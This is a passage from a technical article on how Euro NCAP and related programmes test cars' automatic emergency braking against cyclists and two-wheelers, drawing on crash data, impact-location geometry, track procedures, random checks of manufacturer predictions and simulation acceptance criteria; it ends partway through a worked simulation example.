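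A careful driver might slow down before passing the parked cars. AEB does not, because it reacts only to what it has detected, and the laboratory holds the car's speed constant until AEB intervenes. An automated driving system (ADS) controls its own speed and could reasonably be expected to approach more slowly.

### Crossings on cycle paths

The most common crash in more recent German data involves a much slower car. *The "Typical" Car-Cyclist Collision Under the Microscope*, a 2023 conference paper by Puller, Lucas and colleagues, examined 8,497 crashes that GIDAS recorded between 2000 and 2021. In 28.9% of them, a driver who had to give way hit a cyclist crossing on a cycle path. The cyclist came from the right in 20.9% of all crashes, usually riding against the direction drivers expect, and from the left in 8%. These are the same situations as the first and fifth use cases, but the sample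 is larger and includes drivers regardless of what they intended to do.

Where the researchers knew what the driver and cyclist intended, the driver was turning right in 89% of the crashes with a cyclist from the right and 67% of those with a cyclist from the left. Most of the collisions happened below 13 km/h, and many drivers were just moving off. The researchers think that drivers turning right watch for traffic from the left and so don't look at cyclists from the right, and that they look towards cyclists from the left but fail to notice them. Crash records cannot show where a driver was looking, so this is an interpretation, although they cite an earlier Finnish study that supports it.

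Braking is easy at this speed. With the same delay and braking as above, a car at 13 km/h stops in about 2.5 m. The harder task is to see the cyclist, who approaches from well to the side. If both road users keep a steady speed and are on course to collide, the angle between the car's direction and the cyclist stays roughly constant until the last moment:

tan(angle) = cyclist's speed ÷ car's speed

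A cyclist crossing at 15 km/h is 14° to the side of the car's direction of travel when the car is moving at 60 km/h, but 56° to the side when it is moving at 10 km/h. A sensor that sees 35° to each side would miss the cyclist in the slower case until just before the collision. The low-speed crossing tests therefore mainly check how wide the car's field of view is, and the high-speed tests check how quickly it recognises a cyclist and brakes.

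Euro NCAP's near-side crossing covers the typical German crash only at the lower end of its speed range. The case in which the car moves off is a closer match. The car stands 1 m to the side of an obstruction that completely blocks its sensors, with its front 1.5 m or 2.5 m from the cyclist's line. That line runs 2.5 m beyond the obstruction, so the front of the car is either 1 m past the obstruction's end or level with it. The view of a camera behind the windscreen is probably still blocked, while sensors in the corners of the bumper have a better view. This case is worth 3 points, the most of the seven, and the German data support that weighting.

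Puller and colleagues found that nothing blocked the driver's view in 62% of crashes with a cyclist from the right. Buildings, plants and other fixed features blocked it in 32%, and parked vehicles in 4%. A test with a wall or hedge would therefore represent cycle-path crashes better than one with parked cars. The moving-off case allows a wall or hedge, since the laboratory may choose any obstruction that blocks the sensors. The study doesn't rule out the parked-car test, because it looked only at cycle-path crossings and not at cyclists who ride out between junctions.

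Severity also changes the German ranking. Crashes in which a cyclist on the road crossed from the left in front of a car with right of way ranked fifth by number (416) but second by cyclists killed or seriously injured (142). About a third of these crashes killed or seriously injured the cyclist, compared with 15% of those with a cyclist coming from the right on a cycle path. This supports keeping a test case with a far-side crossing at higher speeds, even though such crashes are much less common.

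German results may not apply where fewer roads have cycle paths beside them. Puller and colleagues expect a bias towards countries with infrastructure like Germany's, and cite a study from Victoria, Australia, in which the most common crash was between a car and a cyclist travelling in opposite directions.

### Cyclists riding along the road

A British study covers the crashes that the German work on junctions leaves out. Chao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors for overtaking, rear-end, and door crashes involving bicycles*, used police records from 1991 to 2020 and excluded junctions, where most bicycle crashes happen. That left 127,637 crashes:

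| Crash away from a junction | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle hits the rear of a bicycle | 44,962 | 35% |
| A vehicle hits a bicycle while overtaking it | 18,350 | 14% |
| A bicycle and an opening door collide | 6,363 | 5% |
| Other | 57,962 | 45% |

Euro NCAP's case with a cyclist riding ahead covers the rear-end crash. None of the seven cases covers a driver who sees a cyclist but passes too closely. The nearest is the same case with the target near the edge of the car's path. Overtaking crashes made up 25% of the British crashes on roads with limits of 40 mph or more, compared with 12% on roads with lower limits, so a test for them would matter most outside towns. Buses and heavy goods vehicles were involved in a quarter of the overtaking crashes, and a car rating cannot influence those.

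Darkness is another difference. Rear-end crashes made up 50% of the crashes on unlit roads at night but 34% of those in daylight, which suggests that a test with a cyclist riding ahead should include darkness. The percentages do not show that riding at night is riskier, because Chao and colleagues compared types of crash and did not know how far people cycled. Euro NCAP runs the equivalent pedestrian cases by day and by night, but the standard cyclist cases only by day. For cyclists, darkness is a robustness layer, for which the manufacturer submits data from real driving and a laboratory runs tests only if Euro NCAP asks.

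Door crashes are a small share of the British total but ranked fourth among the German use cases, and a car door was involved in 10% of the Swedish Volvo crashes. They happen almost entirely in towns. In the British data, doors accounted for 6.2% of crashes on roads with limits of 20–30 mph and 0.5% on faster roads. In the test, someone operates the door about 2 s before the cyclist reaches it, with another car parked 0.5–2 m behind. For full credit, the car must hold all its doors shut from at least 1.7 s before the cyclist arrives until at least 0.4 s after. This leaves the system about a quarter of a second to respond unless it has already detected the cyclist, whom the car behind may partly hide.

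*Triangulating the future* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) presents 20 encounters between cyclists and automated vehicles, based on earlier research and interviews with eight specialists. The specialists thought crashes were most likely in encounters with right-turning vehicles or opening doors, and in more complicated situations. Their ratings agree with the German and Swedish records, but they are weak evidence because they come from only eight people, who probably know those records.

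Berge and colleagues also cite a finding that crossings from the left and right account for 38% of cyclist deaths in Europe. This can be consistent with the death ranking by Wisch and colleagues, who counted near-side and far-side crossings separately. Crashes along the road can rank first among their five types even if the two crossing types together cause more deaths.

### Two-wheelers in China

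The European test cases use a pedal cyclist riding at 10–20 km/h. In China, most two-wheelers in crashes with cars are motorcycles or electric scooters, and many travel much faster. Sui, Zhou and colleagues report in *An Overview of Car-to-Two-Wheeler Accidents in China* that users of two- and three-wheelers account for 35% of the country's road deaths. Chinese regulations limit electric two-wheelers to 25 km/h, but scooter-style models can usually reach 45 km/h, and most cities let them use cycle paths.

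Sui, Lübbe and Bärgman (2019), in *A clustering approach to developing car-to-two-wheeler test scenarios*, applied cluster analysis to 672 crashes from the China In-Depth Accident Study. They grouped the crashes into six typical scenarios based on time of day, whether views were blocked, what the car driver and the rider were doing, and their relative directions. The car and the two-wheeler were on crossing paths in three scenarios, travelling in the same direction in two, and in opposite directions in one.

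One of the six test cases had a rider crossing in front of a car, and another had a rider ahead in the same direction. Both took place in daylight with a clear view and resembled Euro NCAP's tests at the time. The other four included darkness, turning cars or riders, and hidden riders. Euro NCAP has since added turning cars and parked cars that hide the cyclist, so its tests are now closer to the six cases than they were in 2019. It still does not test a cyclist who turns across the path of a car behind.

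Sui reports an average silhouette width of 0.41 for the six clusters, which indicates a weak structure. This measure compares how well each crash fits its own cluster with how well it fits the nearest other one, and its maximum is 1. Using nine clusters raised the value to 0.61, but some of them had too few crashes to be useful. Only 69 of the 672 crashes involved pedal bicycles, so the study provides little evidence about cyclists in the European sense. The database also overrepresents severe crashes. It does not include speeds before impact, so the researchers used the road's speed limit for the car and a range of speeds for the two-wheeler.

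In *Evaluating automated emergency braking performance in simulated car-to-two-wheeler crashes in China* (2021), Sui and two colleagues then tested whether the choice of scenarios affects how well a system appears to perform. They simulated the same AEB system in the tests of C-NCAP, China's rating programme, in their own proposed set of broader tests, and in 113 reconstructed crashes. The system had a 70° field of view and braked 1.1 s before impact.

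| Scenarios | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|
| C-NCAP's tests | 100% |
| Proposed tests | 37% |
| Reconstructed crashes | 46% |

The simulated system thus scored perfectly in the official tests but failed in more than half of the real crashes. Its results in the proposed tests were much closer to those in the real crashes, though the proposed tests were somewhat too hard. The real system would probably do worse in all three sets, because the simulation assumed that the sensors detected every two-wheeler within view, whatever the weather or light.

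The angle formula helps explain the gap. When a car travels at 40 km/h, a cyclist crossing at 20 km/h appears 27° to the side, but a scooter crossing at 45 km/h appears 48° to the side. If the simulated sensor covered 35° to each side, it would detect the cyclist early and the scooter too late. The researchers therefore recommend adding faster crossings, as well as cars and riders that turn while travelling in the same direction. They still expect systems designed for the current tests to prevent some crashes on Chinese roads.

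A European rating is therefore a limited guide to how well a car would protect riders in China. The fastest cyclist in the standard European cases rides at 20 km/h, and a robustness layer raises this to 25 km/h, about half the speed many Chinese scooters can reach. A car could earn every European cyclist point even if its sensors' field of view were too narrow to detect those scooters in time. A programme outside Europe would take less risk in copying the types of encounter than in copying the speeds, which should come from local crashes.

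## Offset and where the impact would fall

Two runs of a cyclist test can use the same speeds and still differ in difficulty, because the cyclist may be on course for the middle of the car's front or for its edge. Test documents call this an offset, but they use the word in two other senses as well:

| Meaning | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impact location | The point across the car's width where the target would be struck if nobody reacted | 25% |
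| Lane-change offset | How far the target moves sideways in a cut-in | 3.5 m for a car, 2.5 m for a motorcycle |
| Initial position offset | How far testers move the target's start or path from the standard one | A start 25% closer, or a path 0.5 m to one side |

One scenario parameter can change without changing the others. For example, a cyclist can start 25% closer and still be on course for the middle of the car.

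### The impact-location scale

Euro NCAP expresses impact location as a percentage of the car's width, excluding mirrors. The near-side edge is 0% and the far-side edge is 100%, so on a car 1.8 m wide, every 10 points equal 18 cm. If a cyclist or motorcyclist would hit the side of the car, the percentage refers to the car's length instead, from 0% at the rear to 100% at the front.

The target also has a width and a length, so the scale needs a fixed point on the target. For a car ahead, this is the centre of its rear. For a bicycle, it is the pedal crank if the cyclist is crossing, the front of the front wheel if the car is turning, and the back of the rear wheel if the cyclist is riding ahead.

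Values outside 0–100% make sense for a car target because half of its width extends to each side of the reference point. If the target is 1.7 m wide and the vehicle under test 1.8 m, the two overlap as follows:

| Impact location | Width of overlap | Share of the test car's width |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.70 m | 94% |
| 25% or 75% | 1.30 m | 72% |
| 0% or 100% | 0.85 m | 47% |
| −25% or 125% | 0.40 m | 22% |

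A bicycle is too narrow for this range. At −25%, its rear wheel would be 45 cm outside the car's edge, and the car would miss the rider altogether. The cyclist cases with a moving car therefore use these locations:

| Case | Impact locations |
|---|---|
| Crossing from the near side, from the far side or from behind parked cars | 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% |
| Riding ahead in the same direction | 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% |
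| Car turns across the oncoming lane, cyclist coming towards it | 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% |
| Car turns towards the near side, cyclist coming towards it | 25%, 50%, 75% |
| Car turns, cyclist riding in the car's original direction | The car's front corner, or three quarters of the way along its side from the rear |

Euro NCAP divides the combinations of speed and location into a standard range and an extended range, which adds variations in both. In the cyclist cases, the standard range is worth eight times as many points as the extended range. A car earns full credit for a combination in the extended range if it slows enough to avoid the worst result band.

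### A crossing cyclist at 25% and 75%

When a 1.8 m wide car hits a cyclist crossing from the near side at an impact location of 25%, the pedals have travelled 0.45 m across the car's path. At 75%, they have travelled 1.35 m. A cyclist riding at 15 km/h (4.17 m/s) covers the 0.9 m difference in about 0.2 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 3 m.

The next table gives the time from when the front wheel, 1 m ahead of the pedals, enters the car's path. The last column gives the constant deceleration that would let the whole 1.9 m bicycle get clear if the car started braking 1 s before impact.

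| Impact location | Time from front wheel entering the path to impact | Distance the car travels in that time | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.28 s | 3.9 m | 6.5 m/s² |
| 25% | 0.35 s | 4.8 m | 6.3 m/s² |
| 50% | 0.46 s | 6.3 m | 5.9 m/s² |
| 75% | 0.56 s | 7.8 m | 5.1 m/s² |
| 90% | 0.63 s | 8.7 m | 4.5 m/s² |

For a cyclist from the near side, a higher impact location makes the collision easier for the car to avoid, because the cyclist is in its path for longer before the impact and needs less extra time to get out of it. The opposite is true for a cyclist from the far side, because the scale still starts at the near-side edge. At 75%, that cyclist has crossed only a quarter of the car's width.

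Even at 90%, a car braking at 8.8 m/s² could not avoid the collision if it waited for the bicycle's front wheel to enter its path. It has to start braking while the cyclist is still beside its path and might yet stop. In simulations for the CATS project, Uittenbogaard, Op den Camp and van Montfort (2016, *CATS Deliverable 5.1*) therefore let AEB brake only once the cyclist could no longer avoid the collision by braking at either 4 or 7 m/s².

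At 15 km/h, a cyclist who brakes at 4 m/s² needs 2.2 m to stop. If a system waits until the front wheel is that close to the car's path, it has 0.87 s before an impact at 25% and 1.08 s before one at 75%. With a total delay of 0.5 s, as in the parked-car example, the car can stop in time from about 23 km/h for the 25% impact and 37 km/h for the 75% impact. Moving the impact point from 25% to 75% therefore raises the highest speed at which the car can avoid the crash by about 14 km/h.

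CATS originally chose one impact location for each case, and moved three of them after trials:

| Case | Draft location | Final location |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the near side | 0% | 50% |
| Crossing from the far side | 50% | 25% |
| Riding ahead | 20% | 25% |

CATS appears to have counted from the side the cyclist came from, so its 25% for the far side corresponds to 75% on the current scale. Trials and simulations had shown that the two draft crossings were about equally difficult, and the partners wanted an easier one and a harder one. They moved the third location because the belt-pulled target wandered sideways and had to stay within the car's width to trigger AEB. Uittenbogaard and colleagues report that the new locations still match the crash data, although the crash data did not prompt the changes. Testing several locations, as Euro NCAP now does, makes the result depend less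 on such choices.

### A rider at the edge of the car's path

At an impact location of 10%, the rear wheel of a cyclist riding ahead is 18 cm inside the edge of a car 1.8 m wide. Euro NCAP lets the car stray 5 cm sideways and the target 15 cm, so in a valid run the wheel could be 2 cm outside the edge. The car would still hit the rider, who is about 50 cm wide.

The car's sensors must make this judgement from much further away. At 60 km/h, a car travels 28 m in 1.7 s. At that distance, a half-degree error in the car's estimated heading shifts its predicted path by 25 cm. This can make a rider appear to be in the car's path when the rider's wheel is 36 cm outside the car's edge and the car would miss the rider by 11 cm.

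Drivers regularly pass cyclists at the edge of the lane, so braking hard for every rider who might be in the way would cause false alarms, as would braking for every car that drifts within its lane. Designers therefore make AEB wait for strong evidence, which delays braking when the rider really is in the path.

Uittenbogaard and colleagues describe an early example, the CATS test of a Volvo XC90 that combined radar and a camera, in October 2015. In the crossing tests, the car usually avoided the collision or reduced the impact speed when the cyclist dummy moved at 10 km/h or less, but it did not brake when the dummy moved at 15 or 20 km/h. The radar detected the dummy with enough confidence, but the camera did not do so early enough, partly because the software looked for a full turn of the pedals and the dummy did not pedal. The designers had set strict detection requirements to avoid false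 alarms.

False alarms also affect the rating. If a car reduces its speed by more than 35 km/h in tests at 40 km/h or above, the manufacturer must submit a dossier showing that the system seldom brakes unnecessarily in real driving. Euro NCAP may check this by testing situations where the car should not brake. It awards points only for responding to a real danger, so the check on braking for riders the car would not have hit depends largely on the quality of this dossier.

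### Steering instead of braking

The closer a cyclist ahead is to the edge of the path, the less the car has to steer, whereas the braking needed is the same at every impact location. The table assumes a rider 50 cm wide, sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² and no delay:

| Impact location | Sideways movement needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.43 m | 0.41 s |
| 25% or 75% | 0.70 m | 0.53 s |
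| 50% | 1.15 m | 0.68 s |

A car at 80 km/h behind a cyclist at 20 km/h must start braking at least 0.95 s before it would hit the cyclist, even if it brakes at 8.8 m/s². For a rider at 10%, it could start steering about half a second later than it would have to start braking. The actual difference is smaller because steering also takes time to build up, and the sideways movement assumed here leaves no gap between car and rider.

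Autonomous emergency steering, one of two kinds of steering system that Euro NCAP accepts, acts without the driver and can earn credit at impact locations in the extended range. It must avoid the collision completely while staying in the lane, check for free space, and brake or give a warning if there is none.

Emergency steering support strengthens a movement that the driver has started. For a cyclist ahead, it can earn credit from 50 km/h, in two ways:

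- At 10% and 75%, the car steers around the rider within its lane. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a centred car 1.8 m wide has 0.85 m on each side, enough for either movement in the table.
- At 25% and 50%, the car may move partly into the next lane on the far side, but only if the system can check that the lane is free. If it is blocked, the car must warn the driver at least 1.7 s before impact, as usual.

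To avoid a rider at 25% or 75%, the car needs to move equally far but in opposite directions. A rider at 75% is easier to pass on the near side, where the car may have no other lane to use. This probably explains why the rules differ.

For a car or motorcycle ahead, steering support can earn credit from 60 km/h. With a car target, the test vehicle must stay in its lane at −25% and 125%, where the overlap is smallest, and may use part of the next lane at 0%, 25% and 50%.

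The manufacturer supplies the test method for both kinds of steering system, and the laboratory runs the tests. This is practical because the systems work differently. However, two cars may earn the same credit in tests of different difficulty.

Steering can also interfere with automatic emergency braking (AEB). Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026), in *Will it stop?*, tested two recent cars against a stationary car target and told the drivers to steer as little as possible, because a car may treat steering as a sign that the driver is in control and suppress AEB. A driver who swerves late and too little for a cyclist at the edge of the path could therefore lose AEB. The researchers also varied the target's sideways position but did not report results for each position, leaving its effect to future work.

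### Cruise control and off-centre targets

Euro NCAP tests ACC at a more extreme impact location than AEB. In one ACC test, the car approaches at 60–90 km/h behind a cyclist riding at 20 km/h, whose rear wheel is in line with the car's near-side edge, an impact location of 0%. The wheel may be up to 10 cm inside the edge but not outside it, so at least half of the rider is in the car's path.

The car earns full credit if ACC reduces the impact speed by more than 30 km/h. At 5 m/s², slowing by 30 km/h takes 1.7 s. From 90 km/h, the car must start braking at a time to collision (TTC) of at least 1.3 s, and after slowing by 30 km/h it is still 40 km/h faster than the cyclist. The car can therefore hit the cyclist and still earn full credit. It may also steer around the cyclist once it has slowed by 15 km/h.

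Testing ACC at 0% and AEB only from 10% is reasonable, since gentle braking for a rider who turns out to be just outside the path does less harm than an emergency stop. ACC can also start braking earlier, before a collision is certain.

In the motorcycle cut-in, the target's rear wheel finishes at 25%, which is 45 cm inside the near-side edge of a car 1.8 m wide. The motorcycle moves 1 m less sideways than the car target in the same time, so its sideways speed is lower:

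| | Car target | Motorcycle target |
|---|---|---|
| Average sideways speed, low-speed case | 0.67 m/s | 0.48 m/s |
| Average sideways speed, high-speed case | 1.13 m/s | 0.81 m/s |
| TTC at the end, low-speed case | 0 s | 0.5 s |
| TTC at the end, high-speed case | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |

A system that recognises cut-ins by sideways speed gets a weaker signal from the motorcycle. One that waits for the target to reach the middle of the lane would never respond, because the motorcycle does not move that far across.

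With a stationary motorcycle at 25%, ACC has to pick out a narrow object near the edge of its path while a much larger one is close by. The laboratory places a car target either in the next lane, 20 cm from the lane marking and level with the motorcycle's rear wheel, or 1 m in front of the motorcycle.

### Shifted starts and paths

The third kind of offset appears in robustness layers. For a crossing cyclist, one layer shortens the distance from the start to the impact point by 25% without changing the impact location. In the diagrams in Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), the near-side cyclist rides 17 m at a steady speed before an impact at 50%. Cutting this by a quarter leaves about 13 m, so the car has about 3 s instead of 4 s to observe the cyclist's steady movement. This tests whether the system needs to observe the cyclist for a long time before it reacts.

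In the turning cases, the target's path moves 0.5 m to one side, and the car must do at least as well as in the standard test. The shortened start is judged more leniently, because the car only has to stay out of the worst result band. Another layer rotates the cyclist's path around the impact point, by 20° for cyclists coming from the near or far side.

A sideways shift has a larger effect when a car drifts slowly. In another test, the vehicle under test drifts over the lane marking towards an oncoming car, with a closing speed of about 140 km/h. At a drift speed of 0.3 m/s, it has 2.75 s between crossing the marking and the impact. Shifting the oncoming car's starting position 0.25 m sideways shortens this to 1.94 s if the shift is towards the vehicle and lengthens it to 3.61 s if the shift is away. Moving the impact location from the standard 90% to 100% has a similar effect, leaving 2.15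 s.

Human steering also moves the impact location. In one layer, a test driver takes over the steering 4 s before impact and steers naturally without watching the target, perhaps looking at a phone. In the turning cases, the impact may be up to 20% of the car's width from the planned location, or 36 cm on a car 1.8 m wide. For a cyclist ahead or crossing, the laboratory compares the result with the nearest combination in the standard range.

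### Where impacts fall in real crashes

Little public evidence shows how impact locations are distributed in cyclist crashes. CATS based its locations on observations of traffic and on severe crashes. Schebdat and van Montfort (2015), in *SafetyAssist*, report that these crashes came from six European countries. However, a match with those data does not show how often impacts fall at 10% or 90%.

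By a rough geometric estimate, the crossing tests cover 39% of the possible impact positions. The estimate assumes that neither the driver nor a cyclist from the near side reacts, and that their arrival times are random. The front of a car 1.8 m wide can then hit the bicycle with the pedals anywhere from 1 m short of the near-side edge to 0.9 m beyond the far-side edge, a range of 3.7 m. The tests from 10% to 90% cover 1.44 m of this. In about half of the collisions, the pedals would be outside the car's width and the car would hit only the front or rear of the bicycle.

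The car is less likely to hit the rider squarely in those collisions, so they probably injure cyclists less on average. The tests may therefore cover a larger share of the severe crashes. Real drivers and cyclists also brake and swerve, and this calculation cannot show how that changes the distribution.

For cyclists ahead, the edge of the path probably matters more. Wisch and colleagues ranked crashes along the road first for deaths but did not break them down by overlap. In Hungary, inappropriate lane changing was the driver's main fault in 26% of crashes between cars and cyclists. Many of these collisions, like the British overtaking crashes, probably began at the car's side or front corner. The AEB tests with a cyclist ahead go no lower than 10% overlap, so they would miss such crashes. The ACC test at 0% covers them only while ACC is on.

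Cars also collide off-centre fairly often. According to *Occupant protection*, by the German insurers' accident researchers (UDV), frontal collisions with a small overlap account for about 15% of all car crashes and 25% of those with a frontal collision. These figures support testing impacts near the edges of the car, but the other party was a car in only 52% of the small-overlap collisions, and the data do not show how many began as rear-end collisions.

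US data suggest indirectly that early AEB was less effective at preventing off-centre crashes. *Characteristics of rear-end crashes involving passenger vehicles with automatic emergency braking* compares striking cars with and without the system in crashes from 2009 to 2016. The odds that the striking car had AEB were 2.35 times as high when it was turning as when it was going straight, and 2.05 times as high when the struck vehicle was changing lanes as when it was slowing or stopped. One would expect this pattern if AEB prevented a larger share of ordinary rear-end crashes than of these.

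Turning and lane-changing vehicles often make contact at a corner of the vehicle, so small overlap may be part of the explanation. But the angle between the vehicles and the late appearance of the struck car could produce the same pattern, and the systems are now a decade old. Euro NCAP's rear-end tests from −25% to 125% cover about three quarters of the sideways positions in which two cars of the widths used above can touch. In the remaining positions, the cars overlap by less than 40 cm.

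## Running the tests on a track and in simulation

A laboratory cannot run every combination of speed and impact location. There are 90 combinations in the three cases where a cyclist crosses in front of a car going straight. Manufacturers therefore predict the result of each one, sometimes by simulation, and the laboratory checks a small random sample on a track. Most of the results behind a car's rating are predictions that nobody outside the company has tested directly.

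### One run with a cyclist

For its frontal-collision tests, Euro NCAP requires a new car on new tyres, carrying 200 kg including the driver and equipment. The track must be dry, nearly level, and free of manhole covers and reflective studs within 5 m of the car's path. There must be no objects nearby that could interfere with the sensors, and the background must be plain, without shiny surfaces or shapes that resemble the target. Laboratories test at 5–40°C, in winds below 10 m/s and, for daytime cases, in light above 2,000 lux, roughly that of an overcast day. The car never drives towards or away from direct sunlight.

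A run with a cyclist crossing from the near side, with the car at 50 km/h, goes like this:

1. One robot turns the steering wheel and another works the accelerator, bringing the car to 50 km/h.
2. A platform carrying the bicycle dummy accelerates out of the car's view, then moves at a steady 15 km/h for the last 17 m, which takes about 4 s.
3. The run counts only if car and dummy stay within tight limits until the car warns or brakes.
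4. Once the car has slowed by 5 km/h, the robot releases the accelerator, because a pressed pedal could override the braking.
5. The run ends when the car stops, hits the dummy, or no longer has the dummy in its path.

Instruments record speed to within 0.1 km/h and position to within 3 cm, 100 times a second. The impact speed is the car's speed when its outline meets an imaginary box around the dummy.

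| | Car | Cyclist dummy |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0 to 1 km/h above the set speed | Within 0.5 km/h |
| Sideways position | Within 5 cm | Within 5 cm |
| Steering wheel movement | Up to 15° per second | – |

The laboratory has to keep the car and dummy synchronised throughout the run, because staying within the speed tolerances does not guarantee the right impact location. A dummy that moved 0.5 km/h too fast for the whole 17 m would end up 57 cm too far across. On a car 1.8 m wide, that would move the impact point from 50% to about 81% of the car's width, making the collision easier to avoid.

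Such a clean setting makes the task easier than on most streets, where posts and other clutter are common. But when two cars get different results, the difference almost certainly comes from the cars.

### Predictions and random checks

Before testing starts, the manufacturer gives Euro NCAP a predicted colour for every cell in the grid of speeds and impact locations. The colours stand for bands of impact speed. For a car approaching a stationary motorcycle at 60 km/h, they are:

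| Colour | Impact speed | Measured speed that confirms the prediction | Share of the points in the standard range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No impact | Below 2 km/h | 100% |
| Yellow | Up to 10 km/h | Up to 12 km/h | 75% |
| Orange | 10–20 km/h | 8–22 km/h | 50% |
| Brown | 20–30 km/h | 18–32 km/h | 25% |
| Red | Above 30 km/h | – | 0% |

The third column includes a tolerance of 2 km/h because results vary between laboratories, in-house tests and simulations. The tolerance applies in both directions, so a car that does slightly better than predicted keeps the predicted colour.

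Euro NCAP then picks cells at random, excluding any the manufacturer predicted would be red. For most scenarios, including all those with cyclists, the laboratory runs three cells from the standard range and two from the extended range. The frontal-collision tests total about 130 runs before any repeats, 30 of them with a cyclist. If a result differs from the prediction, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and both must match the prediction.

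Suppose the standard range of the near-side crossing has 20 cells, and the manufacturer predicts 14 green, three yellow, two orange and one red. The predicted score is (14 + 2.25 + 1) ÷ 20 = 86% of the one point available. The random checks then determine how much of that score the car keeps:

| Predictions confirmed, out of three | Manufacturer used accepted simulations | Manufacturer gave no evidence |
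|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

With two confirmed, the score falls from 0.86 to 0.58 points.

Three checks are too few to catch most small exaggerations. If 10% of all cells were really red and the manufacturer claimed they were green, the laboratory would miss all of them about 73% of the time. But exaggerating slightly lowers the expected score. Without simulations, the manufacturer could expect to keep about 89% of the points, compared with 90% for an honest prediction. If the exaggerated cells were only one colour too good, an honest prediction would earn 97.5%, so the expected loss would be larger, except where the difference fell within the 2 km/h tolerance. This discourages exaggeration reasonably well, but a buyer cannot assume that all of a particular car's predictions are correct.

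Some tests are too dangerous to stage, so laboratories normally don't run head-on tests between cars, rear-end tests in which a car target brakes from above 100 km/h, or crossing or turning tests with a car or motorcycle target moving faster than 60 km/h. For these cases, the manufacturer has to supply simulations or data from its own track, and Euro NCAP randomly chooses which cells need evidence.

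### Robustness layers

The laboratory also adds robustness layers to some of its runs. Ten of them apply to the near-side cyclist crossing:

| Change | Result required | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist 5 km/h faster, or 3 km/h slower | Not red if faster; same colour or better if slower | Laboratory run, if drawn |
| Start 25% closer to the impact point | Not red | Laboratory run, if drawn |
| Path rotated by 20° | Same colour or better | Laboratory run, if drawn |
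| Test driver steers and controls the speed before impact | Same colour or better | Laboratory run, if drawn |
| Pole or other clutter | Not red | Manufacturer's road data; laboratory run on request |
| Darkness | Not red | Manufacturer's road data; laboratory run on request |
| Rain, fog or dirt | System still works | Manufacturer's road data |
| Low sun | System still works | Manufacturer's road data |
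| Target with different colours, shape or accessories | System still works | Manufacturer's road data |
| Rider on a powered standing scooter | System still works | Manufacturer's road data |

For each scenario, Euro NCAP draws one of the first four layers that the manufacturer has claimed, and the laboratory runs the standard-range checks with that layer applied. If a result is worse than predicted, the layer fails and the laboratory repeats the run without it. A layer that fails in two cyclist scenarios counts as failed in all cyclist scenarios.

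The ten layers for the near-side crossing share 0.125 points, or 0.0125 each. Across all the frontal tests with cyclists, a system earns about 0.11 of the 10 available points for still working in rain, fog and dirt. The rating therefore gives manufacturers little reason to improve detection in bad weather, which cannot be tested on a dry track.

Changing the setup can also make a test easier. In one variation of the hidden-cyclist test, Euro NCAP replaces the parked cars with a wall 8.5 m long that stands 3.25 m to the side of the car's path. The cyclist, riding at 10 km/h, is then visible for at least 1.6 s before the impact, compared with 1.04 s in the earlier example, where the parked cars were 1 m to the side. With the wall, a car with a total delay of 0.5 s and braking at 8.8 m/s² could stop from about 71 km/h, which is above the highest test speed of 60 km/h. This variation tests whether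 the system depends on seeing parked cars, but a car could pass it after failing the test with parked cars.

The laboratory places a street-light pole 23 cm thick 2.5 m from the car's centreline and 3.5–4 m in front of the cyclist's path, so that it briefly crosses the line of sight. This is closer to the street clutter that Petersson and colleagues wanted to add to the tests. Another variation puts a dark, stationary SUV behind a cyclist coming from the far side, which makes the cyclist's outline harder to pick out.

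### Accepting simulated results

Manufacturers can produce their predictions by simulation, under rules in Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025). The virtual car runs control software similar to the real car's, and its sensors have the same positions, range and fields of view as the real ones. The simulation can use simplified vehicle dynamics.

The manufacturer can also assume perfect perception in the simulation, so that any object within the sensors' view has a 100% probability of existing. This leaves out recognition delays like that of the Volvo XC90's camera, which was slow to recognise the cyclist dummy in 2015.

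The process has four steps:

1. The manufacturer compares its model with its own track tests in a few qualification cases.
2. It simulates every cell in the range it wants to claim and submits the colours.
3. Euro NCAP picks cells at random, and the laboratory runs them on the track.
4. Euro NCAP's software compares the simulated and physical runs. If they differ too much, the manufacturer may simulate again.

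The comparison has two parts. One measures how well the simulated deceleration curve matches the measured one, using the ISO score, which runs from 0 to 1. The technical specification behind it, ISO/TS 18571, combines four ratings. How close the curves stay to each other makes up 40% of the score, and their timing, size and slope make up 20% each. The other part sets limits on individual errors:

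| Scenarios | Start of braking | Start of warning | Impact speed | Distance left after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target ahead or oncoming | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 1 m/s | 1 m |
| Car turning | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 1 m/s | – |
| Target crossing | 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 1 m/s | – |

The ISO score must be at least 0.5, and at least 75% of the physical checks in each group of scenarios must meet the criteria. The limits in the table and the 0.5 score come from version 1.0 (March 2025), in which Euro NCAP marked them as provisional until it had more data. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance* page now lists version 1.1, so some may have changed.

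A score of 0.5 is a low threshold, since ISO/TS 18571 classes anything up to 0.58 as poor. Before calculating the score, Euro NCAP shifts the simulated curve so that the simulated and real cars start braking at the same moment. The score therefore mainly measures how the car brakes, and the limits on individual errors are needed to detect a model that brakes too early or too late.

### One accepted run and one rejected run

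Suppose a car approaches a stationary motorcycle at 60 km/h and brakes at a constant 8 m/s² as soon as AEB activates. On the track, it starts braking at a time to collision (TTC) of 0.89 s. Two simulations of the same run start slightly earlier:

| | TTC when braking starts | Impact speed | Colour | Error in timing | Error in impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track | 0.89 s | 22.9 km/h | Brown | – | – |
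| Simulation A | 0.93 s | 19.6 km/h | Orange | 0.04 s | 0.9 m/s |
| Simulation B | 0.95 s | 17.8 km/h | Orange | 0.06 s | 1.4 m/s |

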